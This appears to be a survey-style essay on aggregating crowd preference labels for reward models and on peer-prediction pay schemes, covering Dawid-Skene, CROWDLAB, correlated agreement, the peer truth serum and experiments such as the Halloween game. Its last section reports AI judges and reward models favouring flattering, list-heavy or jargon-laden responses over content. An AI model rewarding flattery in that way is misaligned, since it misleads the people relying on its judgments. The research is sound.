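Dawid and Skene's model gives a rater the same accuracy on every item with the same true answer. If some pairs are harder than others, raters will tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, so their errors won't be independent even if no one copies anyone. Suppose every rater is right on 95% of the easy half of the pairs and 60% of the hard half. Their real accuracy is 77.5%, but the algebra above gives 82.6%.

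GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, estimates a number for each item as well as for each rater. In the form that Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) give in *CROWDLAB*, the chance that rater j labels item i correctly is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i}}$$

Here α is the rater's ability and β is higher for easier items. A rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1 and 60% of the time when β = 0.2. As β approaches zero, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%, so GLAD doesn't penalize raters much for their labels on close calls. However, GLAD requires estimating an extra number, β, for every pair, often from only three labels.

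Another variant, MACE, is closest to the commitment-rate model. According to *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), it assumes that a rater either gives the true label or produces noise.

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, replaces the single true answer with the Bradley-Terry scores used to train reward models. Let σ be the Bradley-Terry probability that response A beats response B, and let w be the chance that a rater reports the preference correctly. Then

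$$P(\text{picks A})=w\sigma+(1-w)(1-\sigma)=\frac12+(2w-1)\left(\sigma-\frac12\right)$$

This is the commitment-rate formula with η = 2w − 1 and p = σ. A rater with w = 0.75, or equivalently η = 0.5, turns a 70% preference into a 60% one. Crowd-BT therefore allows for close calls without treating the less popular choice as an error.

It also needs less overlap, because raters don't have to label the same pairs if the same responses appear in different comparisons. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues add that a neural network can calculate the scores from the text, so even unrelated pairs become comparable. A rater's estimated reliability then measures agreement with the reward model being trained, so raters who share any bias the model has learned will look reliable.

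### A classifier as an extra rater

CROWDLAB also uses the content of the items, but it works with any classifier that a project has already trained. For preference pairs, that could be a reward model. CROWDLAB takes a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and the raters' labels:

$$\hat p=\frac{w_M\,\hat p_M+\sum_j w_j\,\hat p_j}{w_M+\sum_j w_j}$$

A rater's label of A counts as a probability P that the answer is A, where P is the average rate at which raters match the majority. When the two answers are equally common, each rater's weight is 2s − 1, where s is how often they agree with other raters on shared items. The classifier's weight is (2c − 1) times the square root of the average overlap, where c is how often the classifier agrees with the majority.

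Suppose one rater has labelled a pair and chosen A, with P = 0.8 and s = 0.75. The reward model gives A a 30% chance and matches the majority 75% of the time elsewhere, and the average overlap is 2.25. The weights are then 0.5 for the rater and 0.75 for the reward model. The combined probability is (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.25 = 50%, so a second label for this pair would be worth buying.

Goh and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images labelled by 511 people, whom they chose largely for their low accuracy. They used each method to pick the 500 majority labels most likely to be wrong. With a moderately accurate classifier, errors were 11.8 times as common in CROWDLAB's selection as in a random one. The figure was 10.0 for GLAD, 8.5 for Dawid-Skene and 4.7 for simple agreement. Adding the classifier's predictions to Dawid-Skene as another rater lowered that method's figure to 5.1, probably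 because this discards how confident each prediction is.

Images of animals and vehicles have right answers that don't depend on taste. There is also no obvious reason for a picture classifier to share the raters' bad habits, whereas a reward model trained on the raters' own labels can learn those habits from them. With Dev, Eli and Fay, the reward model would learn to score longer responses higher, adding a third vote for the shortcut.

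### Applications to preference data

In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) estimate how attentive users are when a chatbot asks them to choose between two responses. Each user sees only their own prompts, so no labels overlap. Instead, the method relies on the two responses always coming from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model on a share μ of prompts, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability ½ + η(μ − ½). Users who choose the two models equally often are probably not reading the responses.

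The labels alone can't separate η from μ. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li propose estimating μ from a few tens of expert labels, but that may be too few when the models are close in quality. With 50 expert labels, an estimate of μ = 0.6 has a standard error of 0.07, so the true value could easily be 0.53 or 0.67. If a user chooses the stronger model 56% of the time, μ = 0.67 implies η of about 0.35, while μ = 0.53 implies η above 1, which is impossible. Pairing models that differ more in quality would make the estimate of η more stable.

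*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) fits the Dawid-Skene model to ordinary preference data, using 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters from MultiPref, with ties allowed. The raters' estimated accuracy averaged 0.646, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three answers. Most raters who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few items, so their low scores reflect too little data more than carelessness. A project should require a minimum number of labels from a rater before acting on that rater's score.

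A careful rater whose queue is full of close comparisons will score lower than an equally careful one with easy pairs, because Huang and colleagues' model uses the same error rates for a rater's close pairs as for the clear ones. Their claim that the scores don't unfairly penalize raters who see many ambiguous comparisons is therefore only partly true, although the model does give less weight to errors on pairs whose answer is uncertain.

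They also fitted the model to HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so they treated all the first-listed labels as one rater's work, all the second-listed labels as another's, and so on. The resulting accuracies, which ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, are therefore for list positions rather than individual raters.

In MultiPref, the latent-class model treated 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under voting, and the project dropped the ties from training. Huang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the remaining pairs. With ordinary voting and DPO, it won 43.7% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests. Using the latent-class labels raised this to 45.4%, and also giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed raised it to 46.6%. But simply dropping the pairs on which raters had said they were least confident gave 45.2%.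 Much of the gain on this test may therefore come from removing close calls, which a project can do without estimating raters' accuracy. On another test, which adjusts for response length, the latent-class labels did better than the confidence filter, by 37.5% to 36.1%.

### Comparisons with majority vote

On questions with objective answers, Dawid-Skene often improves on majority voting. The figures below, from a survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, cover work on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

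| Task | Items | Raters | Errors, majority vote | Errors, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of documents (TREC) | 19,033 | 762 people | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bird species (Bluebird) | 108 | 39 people | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 800 | 164 people | 10.3% | 7.3% |

The gain on Bluebird is large, but it amounts to ten images out of 108. More elaborate methods can do much worse than a simple vote. One that assumes each rater is either reliable or a random guesser got 52% of the TREC items and 40% of the RTE items wrong.

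Dawid-Skene helps most when raters differ widely in accuracy and each item has enough labels for the better raters to outvote the others, and it helps less when all the raters are fairly accurate. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses majority voting for this reason, citing earlier studies in which majority voting beat Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 competent raters.

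Dependent errors limit what any of these methods can gain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI judges from 2024 and 2025 how two sentences relate, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote of the judges was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli measures the dependence by asking how many independent judges would carry as much information as the nine. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the answer for k judges is

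$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

Human raters did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets, but their errors were not independent either. When all nine AI judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. For the same reason, the probabilities a latent-class model gives for its answers are probably too high. Better weights can't solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that when judges share hidden influences, majority voting can do worse than the best possible rule.

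None of these tasks is a matter of taste, where nobody can calculate error rates like those in the table.

### The "true answer" on a matter of taste

When a model like Dawid-Skene runs on preferences, the "true answer" it infers is whatever best explains the labels, usually the view of the largest group of raters who agree with one another. Huang and colleagues say the answers their model infers are not meant to impose a single objective truth on each pair, but in training those answers determine which response the language model learns to produce.

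Suppose three raters all read every response with care, but two prefer concise answers and the third prefers detailed ones. On 44% of pairs, these preferences favor different responses, so the third rater disagrees with the other two. The agreement rates are 100%, 56% and 56%, as they were for Dev, Eli and Fay. The model therefore estimates the accuracy of the two who prefer concise answers at 100% and that of the third at 56%, which converts to a commitment rate of 0.12. We can't tell from the labels whether the two who agree share a shortcut or a preference, or whether the third is careless or a careful rater in the minority.

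A latent-class model can also suppress a minority view more thoroughly than voting does. In a workforce where most people like concise answers, some pairs of answers will by chance go to two raters who like detail and one who doesn't. A vote would record the preference for detail, but the model has already estimated that those two raters are unreliable, so it outputs the third rater's label. If pay depended on estimated accuracy, the two raters would also lose money for reporting their own opinions.

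An alternative is to drop the assumption that each item has a single true answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models each rater as having their own reward function, plus random error, so two careful people can disagree without either being wrong. A project could then measure care by how well a rater's labels fit that rater's own preferences. But this requires many labels per person and, like repeat items, can't detect someone who always picks the longer response.

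For most projects, it is more practical to estimate accuracy only on pairs that the guidelines can decide, such as those where one response makes a factual error or breaks a safety rule. On the remaining pairs, a low score is a reason to give the rater some gold questions. If the rater does well on those, the low score probably reflects a difference of taste, and the project should keep the labels.

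## Paying raters for agreement with their peers

A project can also use overlapping labels to set raters' pay. A peer-consistency bonus depends on how a rater's labels relate to other raters' labels, so it can cover pairs that have no trusted answer. The theory behind it, peer prediction, began with a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. The main difficulty with these bonuses is that raters can often agree without reading anything.

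### Output agreement

In the simplest scheme, output agreement, the project pays a rater a bonus if their label matches that of another, randomly chosen rater who labelled the same pair. The name comes from the ESP game of 2004, in which two players earned points by typing the same label for an image.

Suppose two raters each give the right answer on 80% of pairs. They match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. A rater who flips a coin matches 50% of the time. With a bonus of $1 per match, the careful rater earns an average of 68 cents a pair, 18 cents more than the guesser.

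But if everyone always picks A, every label matches and everyone earns the full dollar without reading anything. Players of the ESP game could similarly score by typing very common labels, so its designers made those labels "taboo words" that earned nothing.

Even without collusion, the bonus has to be large. Liu and Chen (*Learning to Incentivize*, 2016) calculate the smallest bonus that makes careful work worthwhile when everyone else is careful. If careful raters are right 80% of the time and guessers 50%, this bonus is the cost of care divided by 0.18. If skimming a pair saves five minutes and the rater values time at $24 an hour, care costs $2 a pair and the bonus must be about $11.

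Comparing each rater with the majority of several peers is cheaper, because a majority is right more often than one person. With three peers, working carefully raises a rater's chance of a match by 24 percentage points instead of 18, and the necessary bonus falls to about $8.40. But Liu and Chen acknowledge that in both versions raters earn more by colluding on an uninformative answer.

### Subtracting the agreement that comes without reading

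Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a correction that uses several pairs. A rater gains a point for matching a peer on the same pair, then loses a point if the rater's label on a second pair matches the peer's label on a third. The raters don't know which pairs will be used for which comparison. A fuller version bases the penalty on how often each of them gives each answer, instead of on a single comparison.

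If everyone always picks A, each rater gains one point for matching a peer on a shared pair and loses one for matching on different pairs, for a score of 0. A rater who flips a coin matches half the time in both comparisons, so also averages 0. Two independent raters who are each 80% accurate match on 68% of shared pairs. If A and B are equally common, their labels on different pairs match 50% of the time, so each rater averages 0.18 points per item.

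For a rater with accuracy p and a peer with accuracy q, the expected score with balanced answers is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)-\tfrac12=2\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(q-\tfrac12\big)$$

(The last lines of one of Dasgupta and Ghosh's proofs drop a factor of two and give half this value, which doesn't affect their conclusions.)

Because the formula multiplies the two accuracies, a rater's reward for care depends on the peer's effort. Suppose the peer is 80% accurate when careful but guesses on half the pairs. The peer's overall accuracy is then 65%, and the careful rater's expected score falls to 0.09.

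| Share of pairs the peer judges with care | Peer's accuracy | Careful rater's expected score | Value of a point that covers $2 of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.18 | $11 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.09 | $22 |
| 25% | 57.5% | 0.045 | $44 |
| 0% | 50% | 0 | No amount is enough |

The reward also shrinks when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of items are harmless and raters only have to flag the harmful ones, two raters who are each 80% accurate can expect a reward of 0.065 instead of 0.18.

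Preference pairs avoid this imbalance if the project randomizes the order of the responses separately for each rater. A rater who always clicks the left-hand response then picks the same text as a peer only half the time, so even plain output agreement pays them no more than clicking at random. The correction is more useful when the form has a tie button. Raters who all press it on every pair would always match, but the subtraction cancels the pay they would earn from this. Raters who all pick the longer response can still earn money despite both safeguards, because they match far more often on the same pair than on different ones.

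Scores on single pairs are very noisy, and some are negative. Under limited liability, the project can't collect money from a rater who scores −1. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score, but at $11 a point that would pay a coin-flipper $11 a pair and a careful rater $13. It makes more sense to average the scores first and pay only on a positive average.

If all 400 of a rater's weekly pairs have a second label, their average score has a standard error of about 0.035, and a careful rater will almost never fall below zero. If only 40 pairs do, the standard error is 0.11, and about one careful rater in twenty will score below zero in a given week. Shnayder and Parkes therefore considered score variability when they simulated such schemes on three million peer assessments from online courses in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (2016). They link it to fairness,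 risk aversion, and how participants learn.

### What the theorems promise

In an equilibrium, no rater could earn more by changing only their own behaviour. Papers on peer prediction often claim that honesty is an equilibrium, which means only that a rater who expects everyone else to be careful and honest does best by doing the same. Output agreement can satisfy this. But everyone always picking A is also an equilibrium, since a rater who picks anything else won't match the others and won't be paid for agreement.

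A stronger guarantee is that no other equilibrium pays raters more than honest reporting. According to Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, earlier schemes typically lacked this property. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that their scheme has it, provided that raters can't tell items apart before working on them. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, list the scheme's other equilibria and note that one pays the same as honesty, in which raters all judge carefully and then all report the opposite. Raters would have to coordinate to do this and would gain nothing, so it is unlikely to be a problem in a real project.

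A bonus based only on other raters' labels can't offer the strongest guarantee, that honesty is a rater's best strategy whatever the others do. If the peers are all guessing, their labels contain no information about the responses, so reading the responses can't help a rater match those labels. Guessing by everyone is therefore an equilibrium of the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme too, although it earns everyone 0.

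This matters when a project starts with a workforce that already skims. At $22 a point, careful work is worth the effort only for a rater who expects peers to judge more than half their pairs carefully. A rater who expects less care has a reason to skim, and skimming lowers the reward for everyone else. Raters may keep skimming even though all of them would earn more if they all worked carefully.

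Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted raters can remove the equilibrium in which everyone guesses. If there is any chance that a rater's peer is trusted and accurate, careful work earns something on average and guessing still earns 0. Neither the project nor the other raters need to know who the trusted ones are. But the proof assumes the project can raise the value of a point as far as necessary. If trusted raters supply the comparison on 10% of pairs and everyone else guesses, the first rater to start working carefully expects 0.018 points per pair. A point would have to be worth $111 to cover $2 worth of effort per pair.

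One of two assumptions that are doubtful for preference labels is that raters expect their peers to be equally accurate on every item. Raters can see that some pairs are much longer than others. If they expect their peers to skim the long pairs, careful work on those pairs earns less and also takes more time.

The other assumption is that every item has a true answer, which each careful rater finds more than half the time. On a matter of taste where 70% of careful raters prefer A, someone who firmly prefers A expects a score of 0.2 and someone who firmly prefers B expects −0.2. A rater who prefers B and knows they are in the minority would earn more by reporting A, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

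### Graded answers and correlated agreement

The correction can also go wrong when raters have more than two options. Suppose two careful raters use a four-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and choose each option equally often. They give exactly the same answer on 40% of pairs and favour the same response on 80%. Chance alone would give 25% and 50%.

If the project rewards only exact matches, honest raters expect a score of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. If both raters always say "slightly better" for whichever response they favour, they match whenever they favour the same one. Their expected score doubles to 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, even though their labels give the project less information.

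Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, remove this temptation with a scheme called correlated agreement. For every two answers i and j, it compares how often two raters give them on the same item with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\Delta_{ij}=P(i,j)-P(i)\,P(j)$$

Two answers count as a match if their Δ is positive, even if they aren't identical. The project then subtracts matches on different items as before. In the example, "A is much better" and "A is slightly better" occur together more often than chance, so they count as a match and honest raters expect 0.30. When there are only two possible answers and raters agree more often than chance, the scheme is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

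Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and that honesty pays strictly more than any strategy that ignores the item. They call this informed truthfulness. Some misreports can still pay as much as honesty. On the four-point scale, a rater who always calls the response they prefer "slightly better" now earns as much as one who reports how strong each preference is, so this bonus gives raters no incentive to report strength.

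Fine scales often cause this problem. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from online courses. Exact matching was safe on about a third of the questions with three options and on none of those with four or five. On roughly half of all questions, two options were as interchangeable as "much" and "slightly" better in the example, so correlated agreement couldn't reward students for telling them apart.

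The project can estimate Δ from the labels it collects. It can split the items into two halves and use the labels in each half to decide what counts as a match in the other, so that nobody's label on an item affects the rule that scores it. Estimating Δ takes many items, especially when there are many possible answers.

Correlated agreement also assumes that, before reading the items, raters would expect the same mix of answers to each one. Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, give an example with three yes-or-no questions whose usual answers differ. Honest raters can expect an average score of about −0.08, while a rater who always says no can expect about 0.15. They correct this by calculating chance agreement separately for each question, using the mix of other questions it will be compared with. A project that pays one bonus across preference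 pairs, safety flags and factual checks would need this correction or a separate score for each kind of work.

### Paying more for rare answers

The peer truth serum takes another approach to answers that aren't equally common. It pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the answer is:

$$\text{bonus for matching on answer }a=\frac{c}{R(a)}$$

Here R(a) is the share of labels that give answer a, and c is a constant. Suppose 10% of labels are "harmful" and 90% are "harmless". Suppose also that harmful content is easy to miss, so when one careful rater finds an item harmful, another does so only 40% of the time. Under output agreement, the first rater would earn more on average by answering "harmless", which matches the second rater's answer 60% of the time.

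Under the peer truth serum, a rater who finds the item harmful earns an average of 0.4c/0.1 = 4c for answering "harmful" and 0.6c/0.9 = 0.67c for answering "harmless", so the rater should report the problem. A rater who finds the item harmless also earns more by saying so, averaging 1.04c for "harmless" and 0.67c for "harmful".

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the peer truth serum as a generalization of output agreement that needs a weaker assumption. Output agreement requires raters to believe that their own answer is a peer's most likely answer. The peer truth serum requires only that finding an item harmful, for example, raises the chance of a peer saying "harmful" by a larger factor than it raises the chance of any other answer. On preference pairs in random order, each answer makes up 50% of the labels, so the peer truth serum is just output agreement with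 a doubled bonus. It is useful to a preference project for safety flags, ties and other labels where one answer is much more common.

If the shares are fixed in advance, raters can exploit them by all reporting the rarest answer. In the example, everyone who says "harmful" would earn 10c an item. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2016) avoid this by estimating the shares from the labels of a large group. If everyone says "harmful", its share rises to 100% and each match pays only c, compared with an average of 1.33c for honest work.

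The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each rater to give an answer and predict how others will answer. A rater might choose A and predict that 70% of others will too. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so a rater with an unusual opinion isn't automatically penalized. But its guarantees require many people to answer each item, as Dasgupta and Ghosh point out, and few preference projects could afford that.

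### Schemes for comparisons

None of these schemes uses the fact that preference labels are comparisons. If a rater prefers response X to response Y, that gives some information about how each would compare with a third response, Z. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a bonus on this information.

One rater compares X with Y, a second compares Z with Y, and a third compares Z with X. If the first rater picks X, then X is probably good and Y is probably weak, so Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X. The first rater therefore gains a point if the second picks Z over Y and loses a point if the third picks Z over X. If the first rater picks Y instead, the gain and the loss are swapped.

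If all rankings of the three responses are equally likely and each rater is right on 80% of comparisons, the first rater's label agrees with the second's 56% of the time and with the third's 44% of the time, so the first rater's expected score is 0.12. A rater who flips a coin has an expected score of 0. The incentive is weaker than the 0.18 from having two people label the same pair, but each pair needs only one label.

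Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that it pays at least as much as any equilibrium in which all raters follow the same rule. As in the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme, raters who all report the opposite of what they think earn the same as honest ones. The theorem doesn't cover equilibria in which different raters follow different rules, though those would be hard to coordinate. It also doesn't include the cost of effort, but Chen and colleagues say they could add it for a choice between working and not working.

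They assume that raters are alike before they see the responses, and warn that this assumption may fail where preferences are polarized. A rater who likes detailed answers might earn more by misreporting if paired with two who like short ones.

The researchers tested the scheme on an existing survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. With the real rankings, the average payment over 100 random draws would have been positive for more than 75% of 249 people. With random answers, it would have been positive for about half. They chose the 249 from women of similar age and background who had taken more than 300 seconds over their rankings, so that the data would fit the scheme's assumptions better. The result shows that these women's tastes were similar enough for the score to distinguish real answers from random ones. Nobody in the survey knew about the bonus, so the result doesn't show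 how people would respond to one.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model RLHF directly. Their model includes both effort and honesty, and makes the same assumptions about preferences as reward modelling. They define three properties that a good bonus should have, which concern effort, honest reporting, and equilibria in which nobody is informed. They then propose a family of schemes called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three. Until they do, it is a research proposal that projects can't rely on.

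### A game about Halloween sweets

Theory can show which equilibria exist but not which one people will reach. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 schemes for encouraging truthful answers and found limited and generally weak empirical evidence that they work, partly because most are too complex to explain to participants.

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on whether people settle on the honest equilibrium. Nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers played a game in which children visit one of two kinds of house on Halloween, one giving out mostly M&M's and the other mostly gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet from the same house and reported a kind of sweet to a clown, who paid each player according to everyone's claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet.

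Groups of three or four people played 20 or 30 rounds together, and each player could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus their average payment per round. The researchers tried four peer-prediction rules and one flat payment.

| Payment rule | Honest play pays | Everyone naming the same sweet pays | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one peer; M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% of games settled on always saying M&M's |
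| Match one peer; both sweets pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% settled on always saying gummy bears |
| Four players; breaking from a unanimous claim pays more | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
| Four players; unanimous claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| Flat $0.90, playing alone | $0.90 | Not applicable | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

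In the first two versions, players found the answer that paid best and stayed with it. When both sweets paid the same, they coordinated on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Several said in the exit survey that they had done this deliberately.

The last two peer-prediction rules made it unprofitable for players to all name the same sweet. This stopped them from doing so but did not make them honest, because they found other ways to earn money or gave up trying to understand the rule. Only 20% of players under the third rule and 16% under the fourth were honest throughout. Players under the fourth rule earned $0.57 a round on average, more than the $0.50 that honest play would have paid.

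None of the four rules was the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme. Evidence that such schemes do better comes from simulation. Shnayder and colleagues describe a model of how people learn from their earnings, in which honesty is more stable when it pays more than the alternatives.

### Counting devices in a crowd

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) reached a more favourable result in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. The right answer was 34. Some workers first read that earlier images had contained 60 devices on average, which gave them all the same misleading hint. Others read the correct figure or no figure.

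The flat payment was 5 cents, and the other schemes paid 1 cent plus a bonus. The vague scheme offered 4 cents for a "reasonable count", and output agreement paid 4 cents for an answer within one of another worker's. The simplified peer truth serum paid 1 cent for a match near the current average and 6 cents for a match anywhere else. The researchers also tried a simplified Bayesian truth serum. They planned about 100 answers for each of 14 combinations of payment and hint, and measured how far the average answer was from 34.

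| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Vague bonus | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Output agreement | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Peer truth serum | Not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

With the misleading hint, the peer truth serum cut the error from 5.6 to 0.8, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). Output agreement cut it to 3.3, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.13), and the difference between the two bonuses narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The Bayesian truth serum did badly with every hint. The share of workers who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%, which supports Lehmann's point about complexity.

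The result is encouraging but weakly supported, because the experiment used one photograph and the researchers ran the payment schemes one after another instead of assigning workers to them at random. When they repeated the flat-payment scheme at 1 cent instead of 5, the error with the misleading hint was 2.8, half the original figure. So a change in flat pay or in who happened to be online made about as much difference as replacing output agreement with the peer truth serum.

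The measure also hides individual carelessness, since counts of 14 and 54 average exactly 34. The peer truth serum's instructions also told workers that answers near the current average paid little, so workers may have moved away from 60 because of that warning rather than because they counted more carefully.

Other tests of simple agreement bonuses had similar results. Faltings and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 words. A bonus for matching a random peer improved accuracy more than a bonus based on known answers did. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran online opinion polls in which peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic also tested their large-group version of the peer truth serum in an experiment on a university campus.

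### Why the results differ

Players in the Halloween game saw their sweet without any effort, so a bonus couldn't make them try harder and could only give them a reason to lie. Counting devices in a crowd, however, is tedious, so there was carelessness that a bonus could reduce. Gao, Mao and colleagues similarly suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour.

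Coordination was also much easier in the game. The same few people played together for at least 20 rounds, saw one another's claims, and had only two answers to choose from. The workers in Faltings and colleagues' study counted the devices once, without seeing other answers, and could have given any number. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that the number of possible answers is one reason these workers didn't settle on an uninformative answer.

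Preference labelling resembles each experiment in some way. Careful work takes effort, as it did for the people counting devices. But raters choose among only two or three answers, and they work for weeks, much as the Halloween players played many rounds. They may also know one another. Stiennon and colleagues' raters shared a chat room, which helped them apply the guidelines but would also have let them agree on a rule for earning a bonus.

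A project that tries such a bonus should therefore choose a different peer for each pair, hide the peers' identities and labels, and report scores only as totals over many pairs. It should also randomly assign raters to the bonus or to flat pay with the same expected earnings, and compare the two groups on hard gold questions. Agreement between raters would be the wrong measure because it would rise whether the bonus made them more careful or only better at predicting one another.

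## When raters share a shortcut or copy an AI's answer

Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction removes the reward for giving the same answer to every pair. Raters can still raise their scores by using a cue that changes from pair to pair, such as which response is longer. In the earlier example, Dev and Eli always pick the longer response, so their answers match on every shared pair and half the time on different pairs, and each scores 0.5 against the other. Fay, the only one who reads the responses, matches either of them on 56% of shared pairs and scores 0.06. If the project draws each rater's peer at random from the other two, Dev and Eli average 0.28 points a pair and Fay averages 0.06.

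### Why labels alone cannot identify careful work

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that better scoring rules of this kind can't solve the problem. Their main example is students grading one another's essays. A student can read the essay properly or glance at its length, formatting and grammar, and others who glance will notice the same things. In the theory, such a shared shortcut is called a cheap signal.

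The proof covers any bonus that a project calculates only from raters' reports, without knowing in advance how careful reports would be distributed. Nearly all peer-prediction schemes fit this description. For every such bonus, careful, honest work is in some circumstances not the equilibrium that pays raters best (Theorem 1).

The argument works by swapping two signals, careful reading and response length. Suppose the bonus pays more when raters' labels agree strongly (pattern F) than when they agree weakly (pattern F′). Then take a project where careful reading produces F′ and response length produces F. The bonus depends only on the labels, so raters who follow length earn what careful raters would earn in a project where careful reading produced F, which is more than careful raters earn in this one. If the bonus instead pays the same for every pattern, careful work earns no more than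 the shortcut.

Theorem 2 adds the cost of effort, which makes the result stronger. Suppose length and careful reading happen to produce exactly the same pattern of agreement. Both then earn the same expected bonus b, but careful reading costs the rater c:

$$b-c<b$$

Every rater is better off if they all use the shortcut. So under any bonus of this kind, all raters would in some circumstances prefer an equilibrium where nobody reads the responses.

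A larger bonus can make this worse. If a point is worth v dollars and care costs $2 a pair, two careful raters who are each 80% accurate earn 0.18v − 2, while two who go by length earn 0.5v. The shortcut earns about $5.50 more a pair when a point is worth $11, and about $9 more when it is worth $22.

The theorems show that such circumstances exist, but a particular project may avoid them. A project is safe from a given shortcut if careful raters agree with one another more often than raters who use the shortcut, and the extra bonus this earns them is enough to make up for their effort. Preference labelling is unlikely to meet this condition. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, while raters who simply choose the longer response can agree every time.

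Raters also have to use the same shortcut. Gao and colleagues point out that raters could derive an arbitrary one from any text they all see. For example, they could always pick the response whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet, which would work even if the responses were shuffled. Raters would have to agree on that rule beforehand, but each may independently rely on length, a confident tone or an AI's answer to save time.

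### Shortcuts measured in human preferences

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters miss more factual errors when a response sounds confident. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked people on Prolific to mark the errors in the responses. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Raters underestimated the rates of factual errors and of misused information from the prompt by 5 to 8 percentage points for cautious responses and by 17 to 22 points for assertive ones.

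These raters were probably reading the responses rather than clicking at random. In a companion experiment with a similar design, Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses to other prompts, and raters marked them down more than 97% of the time. But a rater who notices an irrelevant response can still accept a confident false claim without checking it.

The models in that study date from 2023. A more recent paper, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the Skywork preference collection. When only one response in a pair contained lists, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. These counts don't show that raters liked the lists themselves, because a response with lists may also have better content.

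To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues had an AI rewrite responses to add one feature while keeping the content the same, and three people judged each pair. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Across the five features tested (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

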